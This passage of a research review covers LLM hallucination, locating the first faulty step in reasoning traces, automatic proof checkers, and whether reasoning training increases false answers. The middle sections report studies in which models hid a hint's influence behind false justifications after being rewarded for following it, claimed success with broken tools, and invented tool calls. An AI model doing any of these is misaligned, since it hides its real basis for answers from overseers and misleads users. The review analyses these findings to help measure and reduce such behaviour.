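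Li and colleagues tested the car-wash question more directly. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven open models preferred "walk" to "drive". They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. In every model, the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both trips. Changing the destination to a car wash raised the odds of "drive" by a factor of about 7 to 24,000, depending on the model.

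The constraint has an effect, contrary to the theorem's simplest assumption, but at short distances the effect was too small to make most models choose driving. At 100 metres, six of the seven models chose walking, and they switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, chose driving at every distance, but mainly because it had little bias towards walking. These results fit the weaker version of the theory, in which the cue and the constraint compete.

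It also means that "drive" can be the right answer for the wrong reason. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small change removes the constraint. For example, a person buying only a gift card at the car wash can walk there. When the constraint was absent, ten models wrongly applied it 12 to 39 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for human raters. Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time the constraint applied but wrong 18 percent of the time when it did not. Tests that use a trick question should therefore include a version without the trick.

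Experiments that control the training data give better evidence for the role of frequency. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on two kinds of artificial statements that shared most of their words. One kind appeared between 2 and 100 times as often as the other. The rate at which the models answered prompts of the rare kind with the common kind's answer rose linearly with the logarithm of that ratio. They also asked OLMo, a model with public training data, who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for relativity, and it named Einstein. The data contained 11,365 mentions of the positive version and 7,265 of the negative one, a fairly small difference.

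Frequency does not always predict errors. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how common a medical concept is and how often models invent a code for it. But its frequencies come from hospital discharge summaries, which may differ from the training text, and it did not compare competing associations. Frequent associations probably cause some misuse of known facts, but TrapQA does not show how much.

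### Isolating a single step

A team at Zhejiang University applied the same idea to single steps in a reasoning trace. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, gave 2,500 mathematics problems to two small models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Thinking. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, served as the judge. For each problem:

1. The small model writes a solution, and the judge compares its answer with the correct one.

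2. If the answer is wrong, the judge finds the first sentence that sends the solution off course.

3. The judge labels the sentence a context conflict if it contradicts the problem or an earlier part of the solution, and a factual error if it is false in itself.

4. The judge turns each factual error into a separate question, and the small model answers it without the rest of the solution. A wrong answer counts as a knowledge gap. A right answer means that the model made an error about something it could get right alone, which the researchers call a "context-sensitive factual hallucination".

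Nearly 70 percent of the wrong solutions fell into this last group. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, errors in this group occurred on 22.8 percent of all problems, compared with 7.1 percent for context conflicts and 3.8 percent for knowledge gaps. When the researchers used GPT-OSS-120B as the judge instead, the group's share of the errors fell from 68 to 59 percent but was still the largest. These totals don't show whether the two judges chose the same sentences.

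The 70 percent figure doesn't measure the share of errors caused by misused stored facts, because the judge's instructions define a "factual" error as a mistake in arithmetic, algebra or the use of a theorem, with 7 × 8 = 54 as one example. In a solution the researchers print, a related model correctly lists the proper divisors of 220 but adds them up to 304 instead of 284, which is an invalid step by the definitions used here.

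A correct answer in isolation also doesn't prove that the context caused the mistake, because a model that adds correctly 95 times out of 100 will usually succeed on a second try anyway. A fairer test would rerun the model several times from just before the error and compare the results with several attempts at the isolated question.

A separate experiment gives better evidence that context matters. When the researchers added irrelevant conditions to primary-school word problems, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 90 to 75 percent. However, a model wrote these conditions, and some may have made the problems unclear.

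### Training a model on its own consistency

If a model usually gets a step right, comparing its attempts at the same problem should reveal the occasional mistake. Hu, Hu and colleagues use this idea in SSC-GRPO, a training method that builds on GRPO. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which a model tries each problem several times and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average.

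SSC-GRPO also scores each step. The model compares a step with each of the other attempts and gives the step +1 if the attempt supports it, −1 if the attempt contradicts it and 0 otherwise. Attempts with correct final answers count four times as much as those with wrong ones. Steps with higher totals then receive up to 20 percent more credit, and steps with lower totals up to 20 percent less. The method needs no outside source of facts, but it can reward a mistake that most attempts share.

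After training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 72.2 percent of the problems, up from 66.3 percent, and context-sensitive errors fell from 22.8 to 16.9 percent. The researchers did not report the same breakdown for ordinary GRPO, so the step scores may account for only part of these gains. Across seven mathematics and hallucination benchmarks, ordinary GRPO raised the average score from 57.8 to 64.3, and SSC-GRPO raised it to 66.0, so most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning in general. The step scores added about 40 percent to the training time.

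### Hallucination or reasoning failure

Researchers disagree about what to call an error that contradicts something the model knows. Both Hu teams call it a hallucination. There is a good case for this, because a user who reads a confident false statement can't tell whether the model lacked the fact or misused it, and the harm is the same either way. The term has also long covered several causes. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) cites a survey that sorts hallucinations into factual gaps, outdated knowledge and reasoning failures.

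The argument for using the term "reasoning failure" is that it points to the cause. Many people take "hallucination" to mean that the model made something up because it didn't know the answer, so they look for missing information. That wouldn't help if the model can already state every fact it needs.

The term "hallucination" also loses much of its meaning if it covers every mistake. Hu, Tong and colleagues treat hallucination as any difference between the model's output probabilities and those of an ideal reasoner, which would include hesitant guesses and simple slips as well.

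The two labels are compatible, because "hallucination" as used here describes only the answer. A wrong choice in TrapQA counts as a hallucination only if the model presents it with confidence, and since the prompt required a choice between two names, a wrong answer could be a guess. DeepSeek's chat model reported an average confidence of 85 percent in its wrong answers, the same as in its right ones, so most of those errors probably qualify. Claude at the low setting reported 62 percent, which is closer to an admitted guess. Advice to walk to the car wash fits the term less well, because it is a bad recommendation rather than a false statement. If the model adds that the user can get the car washed by walking there, that claim is both a hallucination and a result of failed reasoning.

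## Finding the first faulty step in the written reasoning

If a model gets a question wrong when the prompt contains every fact it needs, the error is probably in how it reasoned from those facts. When the provider shows the reasoning trace, a reader can look for where it goes wrong.

### Reading a trace step by step

The check goes as follows:

1. Split the trace into steps, each with one claim or one operation. A sentence that does three multiplications contains three steps.

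2. Note what each step depends on, which may be the question, a supplied document, a remembered fact or an earlier step.

3. Start at the top. For each step, check whether its premises have support, then whether its conclusion follows from them. Mark the first step that fails.

4. Find every later step that uses the faulty one, directly or through other steps. Ignore any line of thought that the model dropped before it answered.

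5. Correct the faulty step and redo the steps that depend on it. Check the remaining steps too, because a trace can contain several unrelated errors.

6. Compare the final answer with what the trace concludes.

The type of error matters as much as its position. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning, separates factual, logical and computational errors. If the problem says that John lives in New York and a step puts him in London, the error is factual, and better logic won't fix the wrong premise. Logical and computational errors are both invalid steps, but a calculator can detect only the computational ones.

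Steps after the first error are hard to judge. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes a trace that drops a pair of parentheses from a logical expression. "Not (False or True)" is false, but without the parentheses it becomes true. Some of the later steps evaluate the altered expression correctly but are useless for the original question. To avoid this ambiguity, the researchers discarded everything after the first error from their dataset. Someone who wants to repair an answer still needs the later steps, because they show how far the error spread.

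The first step that looks wrong may also come after the real mistake. Suppose step 2 of a trace gives a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and a test result in step 6 contradicts it. A checker that only tests whether each step fits the earlier ones may accept step 2 and reject step 6. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore also test whether each step can support the next one, then rewrite suspect steps to see whether the contradiction disappears. A human reader can do the same by working backwards from the first visible contradiction.

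### A diagnostic record with five fields

Yu and colleagues propose a standard record for such a reading, called UIPCA after its five fields.

| Field | What the reader looks for | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| U: unsupported premise | A step starts from a claim without support | Check the source |
| I: invalid inference | A step does not follow from its premises | Redo the step |
| P: propagation | A later step uses a confirmed error | Redo the dependent steps |
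| C: consistency | The answer contradicts the trace | Match the answer to the trace's sound results |
| A: action | Giving the answer broke a rule fixed beforehand | Verify, revise or withhold the answer |

The reader enters 1 for a confirmed failure, 0 for one that the evidence rules out, and ⊥ if the evidence can't settle which. The third value stops a reader from treating a missing step as sound. The A field needs a stated rule, such as "recalculate every figure before sending it to a customer". A correct answer can still break that rule if nobody recalculated its figures.

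Missing facts, recall failures and misused knowledge all look the same in the U field, so the reader still needs probe questions to tell them apart.

Yu and colleagues work through two cases from a dataset in *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In Case A, the model has to find the remainder when 1024 × 1047 × 1050 × 1053 is divided by 33. The usual method is to replace each factor with its remainder and multiply those. The remainders are 1, 24, 27 and 30, and their product leaves a remainder of 3, which is the correct answer. But step 3 of the trace gives the remainder of 1024 as 29, when it is 1 because 33 × 31 is 1023. The trace also gets the other three remainders wrong, multiplies the four numbers and ends with 27.

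The record for Case A has I = 1 and P = 1 because the trace contains an invalid step and builds on it. U is 0, and C is 0 because the answer agrees with the trace. An answer can therefore be consistent with its reasoning and still be wrong. Correcting step 3 alone would not fix the answer, because the other remainders would still be wrong.

In Case B, the model has to decide which of three statements are enough to determine a two-digit number. Steps 2 to 7 correctly show that statement I, combined with either II or III, gives 43. In step 8, the model then treats II and III as enough together too. Both give only the information that the first digit is one larger than the second, which fits nine numbers from 10 to 98. The model chooses option C, which contradicts its own correct results, instead of the right option, E.

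Here I is 1 because of step 8, but P is 0 because no later step uses it. C is 1. The repair is to check step 8 against the statements and then match the sound results to the options. Someone who saw only the two final answers would know that both were wrong but not that they needed different repairs.

A is unknown in both cases, because neither came with a rule for releasing answers.

Errors late in a trace are often not caused by earlier ones. *Omanic* (2026) tested models on four-step questions. The models got the fourth step wrong 33.0 percent of the time when they had to use their own earlier answers, and 28.3 percent of the time when they received the correct ones. Most of the failures at that step would therefore have occurred even if the earlier steps had been right.

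To test whether readers fill in the record the same way, two laboratory members independently annotated 48 traces. In 41 of them, they agreed on where the first error was or that there was none. With so few traces, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 73 to 93 percent. Cohen's kappa was 0.65 for unsupported premises, 0.73 for invalid inferences and 0.86 for propagation, so the annotators disagreed most about whether a premise had support. They agreed completely on contradictions between answer and trace, but found only four.

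Both annotators worked with traces already split into the same 334 steps, so the test doesn't show how well readers agree when they split a trace themselves. The split can change the result, because a reader who puts a correct and a faulty calculation in one step locates the error less precisely. A reader who assumes that every step depends on the one before it will also mistake an isolated slip for one that propagates.

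### How well automatic checkers locate errors

Checking a long trace by hand is slow, so researchers often have another model do it. Wang and colleagues tested four models as checkers on 400 solutions to school mathematics problems, in which people had marked the first error, and on 450 medical traces, some with planted errors. The table gives the results for their own method, in percent.

| Checker | School maths: first error found | School maths: sound traces accepted | Medicine: first error found | Medicine: sound traces accepted |
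|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.7 | 95.3 | 42.2 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76.8 | 90.7 | 38.2 | 72.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70.5 | 92.8 | 27.1 | 86.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68.1 | 94.3 | 40.0 | 71.1 |

No checker found the first error in even half of the flawed medical traces, and DeepSeek-V3.2 also rejected about half of the sound ones. A medical statement can be plausible in isolation even when an earlier decision has already put the diagnosis on the wrong path. These are not the strongest models of late 2026, and newer ones may do better, but a checker's score on arithmetic is clearly a poor guide to its performance in medicine. *GRACE* (2026) describes a similar gap between mathematics and code, where formal checks are possible and step checking is mature, and reasoning over supplied documents, where researchers have hardly explored it.

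Finding the first error is harder than judging individual steps. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers agents that use tools, the best model labelled 81.6 percent of steps correctly but found the first error only 65.8 percent of the time.

Long traces are also harder to check. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) reports that giving a strong model the whole trace along with the correct solution failed on traces longer than 10,000 tokens, because the model struggled to pick out the steps that mattered. Checking each line separately was unreliable too. Anyone using a model as a checker should therefore first reduce the trace to its substantive steps, and keep the original to make sure the reduction hasn't removed the error.

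### Grading whole proofs

Sometimes a reader only needs to know whether an argument is sound. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) asked six models to judge olympiad proofs that human experts had graded. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs a model accepts and the share of flawed proofs it rejects. Scores ranged from 76.6 percent for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

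Suppose a checker is right 87.7 percent of the time on both correct and flawed proofs, and it receives 100 proofs, 20 of them flawed. It would accept two or three of the flawed proofs and reject about ten of the 80 correct ones. More than a third of its rejections would be wrong, so someone should read the checker's objection before discarding a proof.

The checkers typically failed either by repeating the flawed step and approving it, or by supplying a missing argument themselves and passing the proof without mentioning the gap. One of the researchers' prompts uses this tendency to fill gaps by telling the model to repair the proof, then reject the original if the repair was substantial.

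With 12 different prompts, GPT-OSS-120B identified 137 of 140 errors at least once, but with the strictest prompt alone it identified 108. These figures are somewhat uncertain because another model had marked the errors and the researchers checked only 15 of its labels. The prompts that were good for finding errors also led to the rejection of up to 37 percent of correct proofs. To balance catching errors against accepting correct proofs, the researchers combined 12 judgments and accepted a proof if at least eight were favourable. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5 to 85.2 percent.

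Awarding partial credit is harder than accepting or rejecting a proof. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Two experts graded the solutions from 0 to 7, giving the same mark 58 percent of the time and marks within one point of each other 85 percent of the time. None of the 20 models tested matched this level of agreement. Since even the experts often disagreed, a small difference between two proof scores means little if only one person graded them.

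In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) ask models to prove statements that recent research has shown to be false. Any claimed proof must contain an error, so a judge doesn't need to grade it and only has to check whether the model claims to have a proof. On the August 2026 questions, GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have one, while Kimi K3.1 Pro sometimes did. This is good evidence that the best models can resist a false premise in mathematics, but the test doesn't measure how often they write a faulty proof of a true statement.

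### Right answers from wrong steps

Faulty reasoning is easiest to miss when the answer is right. In early 2025, Petrov and colleagues had experts grade models' proofs for that year's USAMO (*Proof or Bluff?*). *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) cites this study among several evaluations that found models with good final-answer scores still wrote proofs with broken logic or unjustified assumptions.

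Ren and colleagues gave 11 newer models questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry and looked for correct answers that rested on a shortcut, such as recalling a formula that the model should have derived or generalising from a few cases. The share of correct answers obtained this way ranged from 8.2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1 percent for GPT-4.1, a much weaker model. Shortcuts appeared in 2.2 percent of all solutions, right or wrong, on easy problems, 28.3 percent on competition problems and 37.4 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

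Some shortcuts are valid, though. In one example, the model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It estimated that the primes were near 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it bypasses the number theory the question was meant to test. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so a match proves the answer is correct. The study therefore partly measures whether models showed the intended skill, so its figures aren't rates of faulty reasoning.

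The figures also depend on a panel of models that judged the solutions. Compared with expert labels, the panel missed 39 percent of shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17 percent of other solutions. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but a panel with these error rates would report too many shortcuts whenever the true share was below about 30 percent. False alarms may be rarer in practice, because the researchers deliberately included many suspicious solutions in the expert-labelled sample.

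The researchers also told models to derive each answer properly or admit that they couldn't. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the strongest version of this instruction cut accuracy from 50.6 to 37.3 percent. The share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell less, from 41.2 to 35.2 percent. So more than half of the lost accuracy had come from answers that used shortcuts, and the rest from sound ones.

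### Whether the trace shows what determined the answer

A faulty step in the written reasoning may not be what led the model to its answer. Shen and colleagues had two experts judge 1,183 traces from four models, all from 2025 or earlier. The experts considered 185 of the 790 traces with correct answers unfaithful, meaning that the trace did not seem to reflect how the model reached its answer. They considered 189 of the 393 traces with wrong answers faithful, so a trace can also accurately record a mistake. The experts couldn't observe the process inside the model, so they relied on visible signs such as skipped steps.

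Anthropic reported a more direct test in April 2025. Researchers added a hint to multiple-choice questions, for example that a Stanford professor favoured answer A, and checked that it had influenced the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its trace 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. For a group of more troubling hints, including one that offered an answer from unauthorised access to the system, Claude's rate was 41 percent and DeepSeek-R1's was 19 percent. Traces that didn't mention the hint were longer on average, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

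Training Claude to make better use of its trace on difficult problems raised the rate at first, but it levelled off at 28 percent on one test and 20 percent on another. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do so more than 99 percent of the time, yet in most settings they mentioned the hint in fewer than 2 percent of cases. They often wrote a false justification instead. A reader could find and correct the first faulty step in such a justification without discovering that the hint had led the model to its answer.

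Other measurements vary widely. *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that R1 described the influence of the professor's supposed opinion 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for a DeepSeek model not trained to reason. Later tests of 12 open reasoning models found overall rates from about 40 to 90 percent. The rate depends on the kind of hint and on which model judges whether a trace acknowledges it, so these percentages don't describe reasoning models in general. Newer Claude models follow wrong hints less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but still follow some.

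In the hint experiments, a model can easily hide the hint's influence because it can copy the suggested answer without writing anything down. Anthropic acknowledges that its questions may not have been hard enough to require a trace, and that a model might be unable to leave out its real reasoning on harder ones. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* argues that complete faithfulness is a very high bar that most safety analyses may not need. It recommends treating the trace as a scratchpad that helps the model remember and plan, not as an account of how the model thinks.

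This reply is convincing for checking correctness. The remainder of 1024 divided by 33 is 1 whatever happened inside the network, so step 3 in Case A is wrong. The reply is weaker for explaining why the model made the error or predicting whether it will happen again. To investigate that, someone can change a step and let the model continue from there. If the answer changes in repeated trials, the step affected it. Shen and colleagues found that planting mistakes this way detected unfaithful traces fairly well in mathematics, where each step tends to matter, but poorly on factual questions, where the answer often stayed the same.

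### When the provider hides the trace

Yu and colleagues use Case A to show what a reader loses when the provider shows only a summary of the trace or nothing. With the full trace, the reader can find the error in step 3 and restart the calculation there. A summary that mentions only modular arithmetic and a remainder of 27 leaves out the faulty steps, so I and P become unknown. Without a summary, C is also unknown.

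Anyone can still check the answer by calculating the remainder from the question and finding that it is 3, not 27. A rule requiring an independent calculation before release would therefore block the wrong answer even if the provider didn't show the trace. For an agent, the reader can also inspect any recorded actions, such as searches or changes to files.

Probe questions and reruns with the facts supplied require only the model's answers, so they also work when no reasoning trace is available. A user can also ask the model to include a complete derivation in its answer, then check each step. But the derivation is new text, so an error in it may differ from the one that made the original answer wrong, and a sound derivation doesn't show that the original reasoning was sound.

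## Whether better reasoning brings more or less hallucination

A longer reasoning trace gives a model more chances to correct mistakes and to add new ones. Better reasoning could therefore reduce or increase hallucination, and researchers have found examples of both.

The dispute began in April 2025, when OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, with a system card, which describes a model's safety tests (OpenAI, 2025). One test, PersonQA, asks questions about people that a model could answer from public information. The table shows the results, in percent, for the new models and for o1, an older reasoning model.

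| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 |
| o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 |
| o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 |

OpenAI published only the first two columns. The last column is based on the assumption that the rates in those two are shares of all questions. This seems right, because on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the two rates add up to 100 percent for o3 and 99 percent for o4-mini.

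On this reading, o3 answered 92 percent of the questions and o1 answered 63 percent. Out of every 100 questions, o3 got 12 more right than o1 and 17 more wrong. Of the answers each model gave, 36 percent of o3's were wrong, compared with 25 percent of o1's. OpenAI explained that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both accurate and inaccurate, but wrote that the cause needed more research. It attributed o4-mini's result to the model's size, since smaller models have less world knowledge.

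Willison (2025) doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines, and noted that OpenAI had apparently shared no further details of PersonQA. The comparison can't show whether reasoning raises hallucination, because o1 is also a reasoning model. Anand, writing for the software vendor AIMon, quotes OpenAI's PersonQA figures for GPT-4.5, which does not write a reasoning trace. Its accuracy was 78 percent and its hallucination rate 19 percent. Both figures are better than o3's, but the two models differ in much more than reasoning.

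### What later models score

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, combined a fast model with a separate thinking model that writes a trace. The table gives the percentages from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) for SimpleQA without web access. The last column is 100 minus the sum of the other two.

| Model | Writes a trace | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 44 | 52 | 4 |
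| GPT-5, fast | No | 46 | 47 | 7 |
| o3 | Yes | 54 | 46 | 0 |
| GPT-5, thinking | Yes | 55 | 40 | 5 |
| o4-mini | Yes | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| GPT-5, thinking mini | Yes | 22 | 26 | 52 |

GPT-5's thinking model got more questions right and fewer wrong than the fast model, but small differences deserve some caution. In April, o3 had scored 49 percent correct and 51 percent wrong on the same test, and OpenAI notes that scores can change because it retests the latest version of each model.

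GPT-5's improvement over o3 was much larger in long answers. In typical ChatGPT conversations with web browsing on, the share of factual claims with an error was 65 percent lower for GPT-5's thinking model than for o3. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-5 Is Here* gives error rates per claim of 22 percent for o3, 4.8 percent for GPT-5 with thinking and 11.6 percent without, but these numbers match OpenAI's figures for the share of responses with at least one major error. With browsing off, o3 made errors in about 24 percent of its claims in biographies and GPT-5's thinking model in about 4 percent, judging by the order of the bars in OpenAI's chart.

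So a reasoning model had a high error rate in April, and the reasoning model that succeeded it had a much lower one in August. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations where users had flagged mistakes. The improvement was especially large at very low reasoning settings, so longer reasoning can't be the main cause. The card's hallucination section gives no PersonQA score, so Astra can't be compared directly with o3.

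### Twelve pairs of models

In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared 12 reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts and grouped them by training method. Some developers first use supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written examples of long reasoning, and then use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Others use only reinforcement learning. A cheaper method uses only fine-tuning, usually on a stronger model's reasoning traces, a practice known as distillation.

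Each model answered 4,326 questions from SimpleQA and 17,944 from TriviaQA without consulting documents. Another model, Qwen3-32B, judged the answers. The table shows the percentage-point difference in accuracy between the reasoning model and its counterpart.

| Training | Pairs | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
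| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| Fine-tuning only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

All four models with the full recipe improved on both tests, while most of the others got worse. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) says this study consistently found more hallucination in reasoning models, but omits the four that improved. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) more accurately says the question is still under debate for models with the full recipe.

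There are two problems with reading these results as hallucination rates. The first is that the researchers measured accuracy, so a model that gave no answer scored the same as one that gave a false answer. For example, DeepMath-Zero, a model trained only by reinforcement learning, had to recall a line from the series *House of the Dragon*. It repeated one invented quotation until it ran out of space and never gave an answer. A reader who saw only final answers would learn nothing from it but would not be misled.

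The other problem is that the two rows use different kinds of counterparts. Yao and colleagues compared all three models in the middle row with the base models they were trained from. In the top row, only one of the four comparisons is with such a base model. Two use a related chat model, and one uses the same model, Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning switched off. Some of the difference between the rows may therefore come from the choice of counterpart rather than the training. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they studied released models and could not control the training data, the number of updates or other settings.

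Their calibration results bear more directly on hallucination. The researchers asked each question ten times and measured the model's confidence as the share of attempts that gave the most common answer. They then calculated the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap shrank from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B, a model with the full recipe, but grew by 0.042 for DeepMath-Zero and by 0.015 and 0.073 for two models with fine-tuning only. At the same accuracy, a model with a larger gap is less useful because the consistency of its answers is a worse guide to whether they are right.

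How much a model's parameters changed doesn't explain the pattern. Of the four models the researchers measured, GLM-4-Z1-32B had the largest change and still improved, while DeepMath-Zero had the smallest and lost 20 points on TriviaQA.

Results for models that read images are less mixed. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they came from, and found more hallucination in the reasoning models across five tests of visual perception. The paper attributes this to reasoning itself because it occurred at two model sizes. But the reasoning models also received additional training data, which could explain the difference.

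### Training that produces invented tools

*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers trained models themselves and measured hallucination as training progressed. They looked at tools, meaning programs that an agent can call to search the web or look up an address. Their benchmark has two requests for each of 296 tools:

- In one, the user names a tool and asks the model to use it, but the model has no tools at all.
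- In the other, the user asks for something that requires a tool, such as a current occupancy rate, and the model has only an irrelevant one.

A model should say that it can't do the task. It hallucinates if it calls a tool that doesn't exist or invents a result. Human reviewers removed requests that a model could partly answer from stored knowledge.

As the models improved at their training tasks through reinforcement learning, they made up more tools. The increase occurred even when the researchers trained them only on mathematics, so the models had not simply learned to call tools at every opportunity. Tool hallucination also rose after fine-tuning on reasoning examples, and when the researchers switched a model from direct answers to step-by-step thinking without training it. Further controls linked the rise more to reasoning than to reinforcement learning in general, and ruled out a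 broader decline in following instructions.

The researchers looked for a cause inside the network by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on primary-school mathematics and comparing its internal activity before and after. On a scale where 1 means identical, similarity stayed above 0.9 for mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers for tool requests. This fits their idea that reasoning training harms other abilities as a side effect. However, tool requests differ from mathematics problems in many ways, so showing that the damage is specific to tools would require a comparison with other prompts unrelated to mathematics. The researchers acknowledge that they have no complete causal account.

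The effect was also hard to undo. ReCall-7B, a model trained to reason with search tools, invented tools in 90 percent of requests where it had no tool and 100 percent of those where it had only an irrelevant one. Telling it not to use tools it didn't have lowered these rates only to 88 and 99 percent. Training it to prefer honest replies lowered the rates to 56 and 71 percent, but its score on ordinary tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

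*The Reasoning Trap* concludes in its abstract that current methods of improving reasoning "inherently amplify tool hallucination". OpenAI's results with GPT-5 are evidence against "inherently". OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks with disabled tools or missing information and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't finish. In a test with broken browsing tools, OpenAI classed 11 percent of the thinking model's responses as deceptive, compared with 61 percent for o3. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts, the rates were 9 percent for the thinking model and 87 percent for o3. The paper's results, which come from open models given single requests, show what can happen when training rewards only success, but developers can also train a model both to reason and to admit failure.

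### Letting the same model think for longer

The evidence that reasoning reduces errors comes mainly from tests of stored knowledge. Two 2026 studies, one by Gekhman and colleagues and one by Calderon and colleagues, found that switching reasoning on lets a model recall facts that it otherwise can't. In the comparison by Yao and colleagues, Qwen3-32B's score on TriviaQA rose from 61.1 to 65.1 percent with reasoning on. These tests compare the same model with reasoning on and off, so differences in training can't explain the gains.

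Better recall does not guarantee fewer false answers. If a model previously declined 20 questions and now answers all of them, ten correctly, its accuracy has improved, but it has also made ten new errors.

*HalluWorld* (2026) measured hallucination directly at different reasoning budgets, using questions about a simulated world whose true state the researchers knew. The table shows the percentage of hallucinated answers.

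| Reasoning budget | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, causal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 7.2 | 19.7 |
| Low | 5.0 | 8.1 | 25.0 |
| Medium | 5.0 | 7.7 | 24.0 |
| High | 4.8 | 8.0 | 25.9 |
| Maximum | not tested | 8.1 | 27.1 |

The overall rates hardly changed, though Claude's rate on questions about cause and effect rose by about seven points. GPT-5.5's rate on the same questions stayed between 24.5 and 25.9 percent. A model can't have memorized the state of a simulated world, so thinking can't help it recall the answers. That may be why thinking showed no benefit on this test but did on the trivia tests.

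*PhantomBench* (2026) tested models beyond the limits of their knowledge and found that reasoning models hallucinated more than other models overall, although they were more likely to abstain when asked whether something existed. But more reasoning did not increase hallucination, and GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one. It often exceeded the length limit at the medium and high settings, so unfinished responses may have affected the comparison. These results suggest that these reasoning models hallucinate more because of their training, and not simply because of the number of tokens they write.

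### A test that requires both effects

Many of these studies measure either reasoning or factual accuracy, or change several things at once. Yu and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test, in which one specified change must improve reasoning and reduce factual reliability while everything else stays the same:

D = 1[ΔR > δ<sub>R</sub> and ΔF < −δ<sub>F</sub>]

ΔR is the change in a reasoning score and ΔF is the change in a factual reliability score, with higher scores better for both. The margins δ<sub>R</sub> and δ<sub>F</sub> are the smallest changes that matter, and researchers must choose them before the experiment. D is 1 if the reasoning score rises by at least δ<sub>R</sub> and the factual score falls by at least δ<sub>F</sub>, and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose both margins are two points and a training method raises a model's mathematics score from 60 to 70. D is 1 if the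 factual score falls from 50 to 45, but 0 if it falls only to 49.

The whole confidence region for the two changes must also lie beyond both margins, so that the result is unlikely to be due to chance. An experiment on thinking time must use the same trained model at every setting. An experiment on training must start every version from the same model and keep the other training choices the same. Each experiment must use the same questions and graders for all versions.

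Yu and colleagues checked 58 sources against this test. None met it, even without the requirements for preset margins and reported uncertainty. The comparison of 12 pairs fails the test because data, rewards and training methods varied together, and it did not separately measure reasoning ability. Gekhman and colleagues observed false facts in traces but did not insert them. Another study switched the thinking mode of one Qwen3 model on and off, but also changed the prompts and sampling settings. Some of that model's right answers became wrong, though its overall accuracy rose.

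*The Reasoning Trap* comes closer to meeting the test. It reports that invented tool calls increased when the training was changed, which is good evidence that the training caused the increase. But the test requires a fall in factual reliability, and Yu and colleagues treat experiments with unavailable tools as evidence of action failures. A model that calls a nonexistent address finder may be as accurate as before about the capital of Australia. An invented tool result is still a hallucination by the definition used here, so the experiments support the claim that reasoning training can increase one type of hallucination, but not the claim that it makes models worse at facts.

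The fact that no study met the test is also not evidence against the effect. A study that never measured reasoning ability could not have met it, however much factual accuracy fell. Yu and colleagues say explicitly that their finding is about how researchers designed and reported their studies, and that it leaves the causal question open. One well-designed experiment could meet the test, but it would establish the effect only for the method and model it studied.

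### Why the rate might rise or fall

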